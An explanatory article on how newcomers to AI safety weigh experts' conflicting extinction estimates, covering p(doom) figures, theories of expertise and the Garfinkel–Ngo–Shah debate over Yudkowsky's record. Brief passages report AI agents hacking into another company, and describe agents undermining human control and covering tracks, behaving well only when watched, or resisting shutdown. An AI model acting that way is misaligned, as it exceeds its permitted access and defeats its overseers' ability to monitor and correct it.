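# Deference and disagreement among AI safety researchers

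## What deference means and why AI safety makes it hard

AI safety is research on preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Senior researchers in the field disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, when it could happen and what work would make it less likely. To defer is to adopt another person's view on one of these questions instead of keeping or forming one's own. Everyone in the field defers to some extent, because the arguments draw on computer science, economics, philosophy and politics, and nobody has time to work through them all.

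Newcomers depend on deference most. A student who must name a doctoral topic this year, or an engineer with a job offer from an AI company, has to decide long before the experts agree. The experts' own choices also conflict, so a newcomer who respects them can't learn from their example whether to work at an AI company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A day later Paul Christiano, a researcher who also considers the danger acute, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he joined because the company could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

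### How far the estimates diverge

Researchers often summarize their view of the danger as p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Coxon's resignation brought these numbers to a wide public, partly because Evan Hubinger supported him by giving his own estimate. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Within days, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected older figures, and NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported the answer that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave the BBC. Amodei's figure below dates from 2025; those of LeCun and Yampolskiy may be older than the September 2026 article that repeats them.

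| Researcher | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), not defined further | none given | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | 4%, rising to 15% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year; three years | Christiano |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | human extinction | ten years | NDTV |
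| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | ten years | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom), not defined further | none given | Axios |

The six researchers were not all estimating the same quantity. A chart on the website of Simon Fraser University, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, carries a caution against direct comparison because definitions of doom, time horizons and conditions vary from one person to the next. Christiano's 15%, for example, covers three years, while Hubinger's 10% covers ten. Spread evenly, those are about 5% and 1% a year, which would make Christiano five times as worried. But he is estimating the chance that humans lose control of AI, after which "most people could die", whereas Hubinger is estimating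 extinction, a narrower outcome, and gives a minimum. The two figures therefore don't show whether the men disagree a good deal or hardly at all.

A p(doom) estimate depends on its conditions as much as on the period it covers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the field's best-known pessimist, declines to give a percentage. According to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he claims that everyone dies if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who nearly agreed with him could still report a modest number. If they thought extinction was 95% likely once such a system existed, but gave governments an 80% chance of preventing anyone from building it, their p(doom) would be 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. That falls within the 10–20% that Hinton has usually given in public, although he may have reached his figure by quite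 different reasoning.

Critics doubt that p(doom) estimates deserve any attention. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data supports them and that they lend scientific authority to a wild claim. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar complaint about Hinton: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026), Hinton replied that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, and that Nvidia profits from rapid development.

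The critics are right that these figures are imprecise, and the people they criticise mostly agree. Hinton has called such figures gut feeling. Christiano presents his as a statement of subjective belief, "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". This imprecision does not show that the danger is small. Huang has put the chance of extinction by 2030 at virtually nil, and he has no more data for that than Hinton has for 10%. Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but also that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. The second claim needs a separate argument, because not knowing the risk does not rule out a low one.

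The spread also appears among AI researchers more broadly, not just those who attract reporters. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which a quarter of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or lower, the median answer was 10%, and another quarter answered 25% or higher. He observes that a layperson can usually trust a consensus, but that here there is none. One of his readers replied that chances of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, a large effort to reduce the risk. This is a fair point about policy, and it gives a newcomer who accepts any figure in that range reason to consider working on the problem. It helps less with choosing a project, which depends on how the catastrophe would happen and how much time remains.

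### The vocabulary of deference

An inside view is a belief that a person holds because they can follow an argument for it themselves. For example, a cyclist who believes that oil will stop a squeak has an inside view if they traced the squeak to a dry chain and understand why oil will help, but not if they believe it only because the shop recommended oil.

An independent impression is what a person would believe about a question if they ignored other people's opinions on it. Suppose a traveller lifts a suitcase and guesses that it weighs 18 kilograms. That guess is an independent impression, but hardly an inside view, because the traveller has no argument for it beyond the pull on their arm. Two companions then lift the case and each guess 23. If the traveller now settles on 21, that is their all-things-considered view, which is what they believe after also counting other people's opinions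 as evidence. The traveller should use 21 when paying the baggage fee. Someone pooling the three guesses should ask the traveller for the 18, because the 21 already includes the companions' guesses.

Published estimates of AI risk are seldom labelled this way, though Christiano calls his "all-things-considered". Hinton may have given both kinds of number at different times. In 2024 he put his personal estimate of the existential threat at more than 50%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His usual figure is 10–20%. The higher number may have been his own impression, and the lower one may have made allowance for colleagues who worry less. He may also have changed his mind, or been estimating a different outcome or period.

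Epistemic deference means giving someone else's opinion more weight than one's own because they are better placed to know. For example, a driver who thinks the brakes feel fine may still replace them on the advice of a mechanic who has measured the pads. Deference to authority means going along with someone's decision because of a role or agreement, whether or not one believes it is right, as when a singer keeps to a conductor's tempo despite finding it too slow. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who drew this distinction, sees a use for both because epistemic deference lets people borrow knowledge that would take years to acquire, and deference to authority lets a group carry out one plan without first persuading every member. Both can be partial. Someone torn between two jobs may follow friends' advice if the decision is close, but not if they strongly prefer one job.

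In a research team, deference to the leader's decisions can easily turn into deference to the leader's beliefs, because the leader usually knows more than a new hire and also has the right to set the agenda. A new hire who runs the leader's experiments has agreed to work on a plan, but that agreement is not evidence that the plan is the best available. If they later repeat the plan's assumptions as their own opinion, which a junior person who wants to fit in has some reason to do, outsiders will mistake their compliance for independent support. New hires can prevent much of this by stating their own view when they accept the decision, for example by saying, "I am doing it your way, though the other way looks better to me."

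Forecasters use some of the same words with other meanings. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran tournaments to find out who predicts world events well, and the forecasters who follow him contrast an inside view with an outside view. To them, an outside view is a forecast that starts from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. An inside view is a judgement, often an intuitive one, based on the particulars of the case. A couple who plan a new kitchen step by step and estimate six weeks are taking the inside view. The outside view would start from the four months that their neighbours' kitchens took, and forecasters generally advise people to start there.

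In AI safety, "outside view" often means believing something because people one respects believe it. AI safety researchers may therefore tell a newcomer to form an inside view while forecasters say to distrust inside views, and the two pieces of advice don't contradict each other. A researcher who has worked out a base rate and can defend its use holds an inside view in the AI safety sense and an outside view in Tetlock's.

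### What sets the field apart

In most professions, people defer to experts whose results can be checked. Hospitals count how many of a surgeon's patients die, and trained mathematicians can check a colleague's proof line by line. AI safety has no comparable check for its central question, whether AI will take control from humanity, because no AI system has done so yet and there are no past cases for estimating how likely it is.

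Waiting for events would not quickly separate good judges from bad ones either. Suppose an observer finds two researchers equally credible, and one puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% while the other puts it at 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the first researcher will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%. The observer should then favour the second in the ratio 99 to 90, which raises their confidence in that researcher from 50% to about 52%. If the first researcher had said 50%, the ratio would be about two to one, which is still weak evidence of expertise. Survival would clearly discredit only an estimate that extinction by a given date was close to certain. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to credit the researcher who had given it the higher probability.

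Smaller events happen sooner, but their meaning is open to dispute. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Christiano regards recent incidents as public evidence for an old theoretical worry that training agents to maximise reward could motivate them to undermine human control and cover their tracks. Axios acknowledged that some recent cases resemble the rogue behaviour that researchers fear, but it also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that present systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Both statements can be true, and it remains unclear how much anyone should infer about far more capable systems from the misconduct of today's agents.

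Readers also often can't use a journal's reputation as a rough filter, so they have to look for other signs of expertise. Much of the field's argument takes place on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and on personal blogs and social media. Authors there can respond to a new system within days and readers can object within hours, but the texts are not peer reviewed. The estimates in the table are typical. Christiano put his in a footnote to a blog post, Hubinger posted his on X, and Hinton gave his in a television interview.

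A small number of people also supplied the arguments that people who entered the field later learned, so agreement among many researchers may go back to a few sources. Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued since the 2000s that superhuman AI would be lethal by default. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many academics to the argument.

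Other recurring figures became known for their work at AI companies and at organisations that fund and study AI safety. Christiano was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to a list of p(doom) figures by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the field's research. Ajeya Cotra was working there in 2020 when she wrote an influential forecast of AI's arrival that used the human brain as a yardstick for computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*.

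Hinton and Bengio had already made their reputations in mainstream machine learning when they came to the subject. Hinton left Google in 2023, has since warned repeatedly about advanced AI, and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, as NDTV Profit recounts in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger long before Hinton and Bengio took it up in public, so a newcomer who defers to the most distinguished scientists will choose different people from one who defers to those who have spent longest on the question. Distinguished scientists also disagree with one another about the danger, as Hinton and Bengio do with LeCun, with whom they shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

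## How a newcomer can judge which experts to trust

A newcomer who can't work through all the arguments has to judge the people who make them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject that they would trust to settle the dispute, and no time to become an expert. Goldman thought the novice could still use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

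He also distinguished two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, experts hold many true beliefs about their field's main questions and can use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense, experts know the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. Newcomers to AI safety can find experts of the weaker kind fairly easily, but a researcher who knows every published argument about AI takeover may still be wrong about whether it will happen.

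### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An argument helps a novice directly if the novice can see that its premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Goldman expected this to be rare, because experts rely on what he called esoteric statements, which outsiders can't check. People new to AI safety may not notice the problem, since much of the debate is in plain English. For example, anyone can understand the claim that an AI system might learn to behave well only while people are watching. But to judge how likely this is, a reader needs to know how training shapes a system, and researchers who know a great deal about that still disagree.

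A novice can also watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other often has no answer, the first probably knows more, even though the novice can't assess the answers. Goldman called this dialectical superiority. He warned against relying on a quick, polished manner, which an expert can get from practice or coaching. The test rarely separates the well-known disputants in AI safety, because they nearly always have an answer. Silence on a forum is also hard to interpret, because a researcher who doesn't reply may just not have time.

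Goldman showed that agreement from other experts can be worthless as evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, even a hundred of them add no support to his opinion, however often he is right, because they would also agree with him when he was wrong. A second person's agreement is evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a colleague endorses 80% of a leader's correct conclusions and 80% of the mistaken ones, the endorsements are no evidence. If the colleague endorsed only 40% of the mistaken ones, each endorsement would double the odds that the leader was right.

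A dispute about Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to apply this test. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates special weight. One reader answered that Nate Soares, whom the reader considered just as capable, had entered the field much later and reached a similar p(doom) for similar reasons. Another reader pointed out that Soares was the executive director of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky cofounded, and could hardly have got the job if he had disagreed. If MIRI would only have appointed someone who agreed, the director's agreement is not additional evidence. Soares's decision to accept the arguments in the first place may still be evidence if he examined them critically, but people who examined them just as critically and rejected them were never candidates for the post.

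The same selection affects the whole field, because people who find the case for AI risk weak mostly work on something else. A count of AI safety researchers therefore leaves out many of the doubters. Garfinkel suggested that averaging the views of smart people who have studied the question would be better than following Yudkowsky, but he warned that these people might overestimate the danger because of this selection. A count of machine learning researchers includes more doubters, but also many people who have spent little time on the question. Goldman concluded that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another, but a newcomer rarely knows enough about either trait to compare the groups this way.

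Credentials are also a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider the basics. Their value therefore depends on the judgment of the people who award them. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can build and test AI systems, a skill that others can check. No comparable qualification exists for predicting what far more capable systems will do, and Turing Award winners disagree about it. A job at a respected safety organisation shows that a few senior people thought well of the applicant, perhaps partly because the applicant agreed with them. A newcomer can't conclude much from a lack of credentials either. Yudkowsky has no conventional ones, and even Garfinkel thinks that some people dismiss him too readily for that reason.

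Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A newcomer to AI safety can see that an executive who sells AI has a reason to play down the danger. A safety organisation also has a reason to play it up, since its donors give because they are worried. Goldman noted that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to win funding, and that novices have difficulty detecting this. It is a better sign of trustworthiness when experts speak against their own interests, as when employees of an AI company warn about its products, although such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are.

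Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example was a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Verified experts can then vouch for others, including their students, so a novice needs to check only a few people directly.

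Nobody can have a track record of predicting AI takeover, but researchers do forecast nearer events, such as when an AI system will pass a certain test or how much revenue AI companies will earn. A good record on these questions is evidence of general judgement and knowledge of AI, but it may not carry over to questions about control. A forecaster might predict test scores well by tracking how much computing power companies buy, yet have no special insight into whether a highly capable system would resist being switched off.

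### Fields where it takes an expert to recognise one

Goldman's test of track records works only if outsiders can see some of an expert's successes. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), examined what happens when they can't see any. He compared fields by whether a non-expert can tell good results from bad. A driver can tell whether a mechanic has fixed the car. Passengers can't follow aeronautical engineering, but they know planes rarely crash, so they have reason to trust the profession and the licences it issues.

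Outsiders can't test particle physics directly, but they can check it indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen called a field a cognitive island if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to another field that has one. On a cognitive island, only people who already have some expertise can identify the experts. He thought morality and art were the most likely examples and philosophy a possible one, but he did not discuss AI safety.

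Some of AI safety is not a cognitive island, because outsiders can test claims such as that a new training method will make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. They can make the requests and see whether it refuses. But these results are much weaker evidence about the danger of a takeover than working reactors are about physics, because today's chatbots could work equally well whether or not a future system would seize power. Nguyen used the term "cognitive swamp" for fields that outsiders could check in principle but find very hard to check in practice, and he thought high finance before the mortgage crash might have been one. The term suits AI safety's larger questions, where some evidence exists but is so indirect that newcomers struggle to use it.

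In a field like AI safety, people's mistakes influence whom they trust. Suppose a newcomer assumes that advanced AI will be like other software and do roughly what its makers specify. They will find researchers who share this assumption sensible and the others fanciful, so they will read more of the first group and become more confident. A newcomer who starts by assuming that any powerful mind seeks power can become just as confident of the opposite view. Nguyen called this a runaway echo chamber, and stressed that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

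Nguyen rejected the view that expert advice is useless on a cognitive island, because people with moderately good judgement can choose advisers who will improve it. But people with bad judgement will choose bad advisers, so advice can't make up for their poor judgement. This gives newcomers an extra reason to study the subject before they defer, since even partial knowledge helps them choose better advisers. They also have reason to choose a few advisers for something other than persuasive arguments, such as success at forecasts that anyone can check.

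### Whether to trust superforecasters

A newcomer might turn to superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on past questions, mostly about events within a year or so. Many of them consider extinction from AI very unlikely. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued that their views on AI risk should have essentially no effect on other people's views. He made this argument in an online thread that must date from late 2025 or 2026, since he mentions who did best in a forecasting competition about AI in 2025.

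Larsen would defer to someone for any of four reasons:

- They have a visibly good record on the very subject in question, because people with good judgement in their own field often have wild opinions outside it.
- Their profession selects strongly for true beliefs. He would trust a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics, because other mathematicians can check it, but he is less inclined to trust philosophers or sociologists in this way.
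- They regularly change his mind with correct arguments and rarely make bad ones. He would then trust their conclusions even where he couldn't follow the whole argument.
- They are much cleverer than he is and probably honest, though he noted that a few centuries ago this rule would have led people to adopt the superstitions of the cleverest.

Larsen found that superforecasters met none of these conditions. They had repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests, and he did not think that forecasting tournaments select people nearly as strictly as mathematics does. The few he had talked to about AI struck him as reasonable people who knew little about it. They argued mainly that new technologies have hardly ever threatened humanity with extinction. Larsen thought this was the wrong base rate because a superintelligent AI would be more like a new and smarter species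 than an ordinary technology. He saw no more reason to defer to superforecasters for their intelligence than to defer to someone with a perfect score on a university entrance test.

Others in the thread supported him from experience. A former employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus had often asked professional forecasters about AI risk and found that they neither knew the arguments nor wanted to discuss them. When someone suggested that the forecasters might simply disagree, the former employee answered that they would then have had counterarguments. These are impressions from private conversations, and people who expect forecasters to be ignorant may notice the ignorant ones more. Still, a newcomer could check whether superforecasters know the arguments by reading the reasons they have published.

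A commenter who shared many of Larsen's criticisms wrote the fullest reply in the thread. The commenter pointed out that AI risk depends on what the systems can do, on regulation and on how quickly businesses adopt AI, and that nobody has a proven record on all three. Larsen's requirement of a record in the exact domain would therefore rule out the AI specialists too. The commenter proposed starting from the superforecasters' view and moving towards the specialists who had been more accurate about AI, though someone would have to work out how far. The commenter added that people often give their own opinion too much weight when they find no clear expert.

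This reply is right about the specialists, but it doesn't show that superforecasters are the best starting point. If no track record covers the whole question, the superforecasters' record doesn't either, and their success with elections and wars may be less relevant than the specialists' success with AI. Each group has evidence that the other lacks, and nobody in the thread calculates how much either should count.

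The reply also objected that Larsen's argument was partly circular, because he used his own view of AI to dismiss people for not sharing it. Larsen accepted that he was relying on his own views but denied that this was circular. One good reason to defer to people is that they make correct arguments, he said, and he could only judge arguments by using his own judgment. Everybody has to do that, but it leaves him open to the trap that Nguyen described. If AI did turn out to be more like an ordinary technology than a new species, his test would have led him to reject the forecasters who were right. His evidence about their past forecasts doesn't have this weakness, because someone who thinks AI is harmless can also look up how often superforecasters underestimated its progress. A newcomer should therefore give that evidence more weight than Larsen's opinion of the forecasters' arguments.

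### Yudkowsky's track record

Garfinkel's post about Yudkowsky is the most detailed attempt to judge one AI safety researcher by past predictions. He wrote most of it after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay that treated human extinction by AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel put the risk this century from AI that escapes human control at a low or middling single-digit percentage. He thought the essay had frightened people, especially newcomers, mainly because of who wrote it. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had spent a long time on the subject. He did not tell them to ignore Yudkowsky, who has himself warned against too much deference.

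Garfinkel considered two of his examples fairly clear. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly and to wipe out humanity by default. He guessed it would arrive "no later than 2010". As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which originally planned to build a superhuman AI before anyone could misuse nanotechnology.

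In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to produce an AI that would exceed human abilities sometime between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute announced a new programming language, Flare, for the purpose and claimed that it could solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel found little sign that later AI research had built on the technical work of this period.

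Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is relevant because it resembles his present view of AI. In both cases he was much more confident than other people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. But he expected extinction to follow the technology's arrival, and it did not arrive when he predicted. The failed forecast shows that he was wrong about the date, but it doesn't show whether he was wrong about the danger. It is therefore better evidence against his sense of timing than against his belief that superhuman AI would be lethal.

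Garfinkel's main disputed example is a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with a few deep insights might write an AI in a basement, with little computing power. The AI would then rewrite its own code and become vastly more capable. When Hanson asked how big the jump would be, Yudkowsky allowed that the world economy might quickly grow by many factors of ten once the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and data.

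AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of both, so Garfinkel judged that Hanson had been closer to the truth. He also thought Yudkowsky's reasons were weak for such an extreme forecast. One was that human genes fit into less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the design of an intelligent mind can be short. Garfinkel observed that a short design could still need a huge amount of computing power to produce anything intelligent.

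This example is harder to score than the other two because no AI has yet gone through the stage that the debate was about. Large computers have clearly mattered more to the development of today's systems than Yudkowsky expected. A later AI could still improve itself abruptly, and researchers disagree about that, although many have moved away from expecting it. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's views were more reasonable than Hanson's in some other respects.

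Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had overrated his own arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the published case for it still had large gaps. In 2016 he emphasised coherence arguments, which use a mathematical theorem to predict how advanced AI will behave. According to the theorem, an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Several researchers have since objected that this implies little about what real systems will do. A newcomer can't hold Yudkowsky's use of these arguments against him without first deciding who is right about the theorem, which takes expertise that newcomers lack.

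### How much a list of failures proves

Garfinkel described the examples in his post as cherry-picked. He wrote that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something. He normally disapproves of cherry-picking, but hoped it was fair in this case because many people already revere Yudkowsky, who often draws attention to his own successes. Critics complained that the title implied a balanced assessment. Garfinkel had a good defence for using old examples, which is that only old forecasts of this sort have had time to fail clearly.

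The selection of the predictions is a more serious problem than the age. Two failed predictions lower Yudkowsky's standing relative to other researchers only if a similar search through their old writing would find fewer or milder ones. Nobody did that search, and most other researchers left much less old writing to search. Garfinkel later acknowledged that one might be able to compile such a list about any public intellectual, though he doubted that the nanotechnology episode had many parallels. People of 20 often write foolish essays, but they rarely start an organisation and spend years acting on the belief that a technology is about to kill everyone. One commenter, however, thought better of someone who acts on an unusual belief than of someone who merely holds it. Acting on a belief shows sincerity and initiative, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate.

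In his reflections after the discussion, Garfinkel agreed that he had not adequately supported his main claim. He had set Yudkowsky's long study of the subject against his record of overconfidence without doing much to show how the two balance. He thought he should either have argued for a particular balance or have presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining where the examples came from. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that a dramatic, overconfident prediction had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. When he wrote the post, he used the first examples that occurred to him, then dropped the claim that they were representative because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

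He would have changed some of the examples too. He wanted to claim only that the arguments available in the 2000s did not justify great confidence in a sudden takeoff, not that researchers now agree it won't happen. He might have left out the coherence arguments, after commenters proposed a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky had meant by them. Another commenter noticed that the reflections still referred to every stage of Yudkowsky's career, although the two clear failures both came from its very beginning.

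Garfinkel still believed that the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also argued more generally that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers are worth listening to because they have usually thought about their idea for longer than anyone else. But they may be attached to it, and some were early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel cited Karnofsky, who was publicly dismissive of AI risk, then came to take it seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had been slow.

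Newcomers have good reason to distrust the dates Yudkowsky predicts and his near-certainty, but little reason on this evidence to discard his arguments. Most can act on that without settling the dispute. Several of his defenders in the discussion also called him overconfident. One, who thought Yudkowsky had been among the best people in the world to listen to about AI risk, recommended moving towards his estimates without adopting them.

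### Estimates or worldviews

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that researchers without embarrassing predictions have mostly avoided them by never making a big claim. In his view, deference is useful mainly for deciding which ideas to take seriously, because there are so many possible ideas and very few people produce important ones. He thought it matters much less whether a thinker is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time.

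He also saw a danger in rewarding calibration. Some people publish their independent impressions, while others publish all-things-considered views, which already give weight to their colleagues' opinions. The second group will tend to look better calibrated because their estimates are less extreme. Newcomers who defer to this group will be relying on people who are themselves deferring, and may ignore those who did the original thinking.

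Garfinkel answered that even if Yudkowsky was unusually original, his probabilities didn't necessarily deserve unusual weight. Garfinkel's readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. Ngo's remark about published views supports Garfinkel's argument, perhaps more than Ngo intended. If Yudkowsky's estimate leaves out what other people think, a newcomer who wants an all-things-considered view has to adjust it for their opinions.

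Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that Ngo's advice suited researchers, whose job is to find new ideas, but not people who must make decisions now. A funder who has to divide money between AI and biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks) needs actual probabilities. Ngo replied that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, this would rarely change whether a grant in such an uncertain field was worth making. Shah thought the differences were far larger, and gave several examples.

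Biosecurity work intended to prevent extinction makes a difference only if AI doesn't kill everyone first, so its value depends on the chance of doom from AI. Shah believed that Yudkowsky put that chance at about 99.99%, which would reduce the value of the work by a factor of 10,000. Shah's own figure was below 50%, which reduces it by a factor of less than two, so their valuations would differ by a factor of at least 5,000. But Shah had the 99.99% only second-hand, and another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%. In that case the valuations would differ by a factor of 10 or somewhat more, which could still change where a funder gives money.

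Another example was a hypothetical organisation to improve Yudkowsky's health and help him manage projects. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would expect this to cut the risk of catastrophe by perhaps 10 percentage points, and the rest of the field, fully funded, to cut it by no more than 0.01. By those estimates, the organisation would be 1,000 times as valuable as everyone else's work. Shah thought it 10 to 100 times less valuable. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

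Ngo responded with a sum about the same organisation. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Yudkowsky might consider that 90% likely, while Ngo considered it 10% likely. Nobody in the discussion was proposing to adopt Yudkowsky's 90%, so Ngo halved it to correct for overconfidence. He then gave the corrected figure 30% of the weight, and his own 10% the remaining 70%:

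0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

On Ngo's own view, the organisation was worth 0.1. Giving substantial weight to a corrected version of Yudkowsky's view roughly doubles that to 0.205, which Ngo considered a small change.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. For simplicity, Ngo supposed that every other AI safety researcher shared his view. He chose the 30% and the halving as illustrations rather than basing them on evidence. Most importantly, he assumed that everyone would assign the organisation the same fixed value if Yudkowsky's claims are right and no value if they are wrong, so people could disagree only about the probability that the claims are right. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, Yudkowsky could value the organisation at no more than ten times Ngo's starting value of 0.1. Shah objected that, by this reasoning, hardly any charitable project could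 be much better than another.

Weighted averaging does handle Shah's biosecurity example. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity survives AI, and gives 30% weight to Yudkowsky's supposed 0.01% without adjusting it. The combined chance of survival is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Biosecurity work then loses just under 30% of its value, rather than the 99.98% it would lose if the funder adopted Yudkowsky's estimate outright. Even an estimate of zero would reduce the value by only 30%, the weight the funder gives Yudkowsky.

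The health example gives a different result because Yudkowsky supposedly values a project far more than others do. Suppose a funder expects the rest of the field to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points and the health organisation to reduce it by 0.1, a ratio of 100 to 1. The funder then gives Yudkowsky's views 30% of the weight, halving his supposed 10 points for the organisation to 5 and keeping his 0.01 for the rest of the field. The organisation is now worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.57 points, and the rest of the field about 7. The ratio has fallen more than twentyfold, from 100 to about 4.5. Ngo's sum doesn't show such changes because it compares probabilities and leaves out how much each person thinks is at stake. Shah was therefore right that deference can greatly alter priorities, at least if Yudkowsky values the project anywhere near as highly as Shah supposed.

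### Dividing resources among worldviews

Ngo then explained that he didn't want to average estimates. Deferring question by question can combine beliefs that don't belong together. For instance, someone might copy Yudkowsky's view that AI is overwhelmingly important and move all their money to it, without noticing that he also expects money to achieve very little there. Ngo proposed starting from worldviews, meaning each person's connected set of beliefs about a subject, including what people should do about it. He would work out which actions follow from each worldview, then find a compromise that follows each one on the questions most important within it. He later expanded the idea into an essay, "Making decisions using multiple worldviews".

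Shah restated the proposal as a procedure in which a person picks a panel of experts, gives each a weight, and spends resources on each expert's recommendations in proportion to that weight. Ngo accepted this with changes. He wanted the weights to reflect how well an expert's past advice would have worked out, not only how accurate their beliefs were, because someone might foresee the future without knowing how to improve it. Shah found the procedure reasonable but thought it left Garfinkel's question open. Cutting an expert's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources elsewhere, so evidence about how far to trust Yudkowsky still matters.

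They then argued about what that evidence should be. Shah gave rough scores out of ten to three ways of choosing the weights.

| Evidence about an expert | How easy it is to judge | How well it predicts the value of their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 |
| Coherence of their worldview | 3 | 2 |
| What their past advice would have achieved | 1 | 7 |

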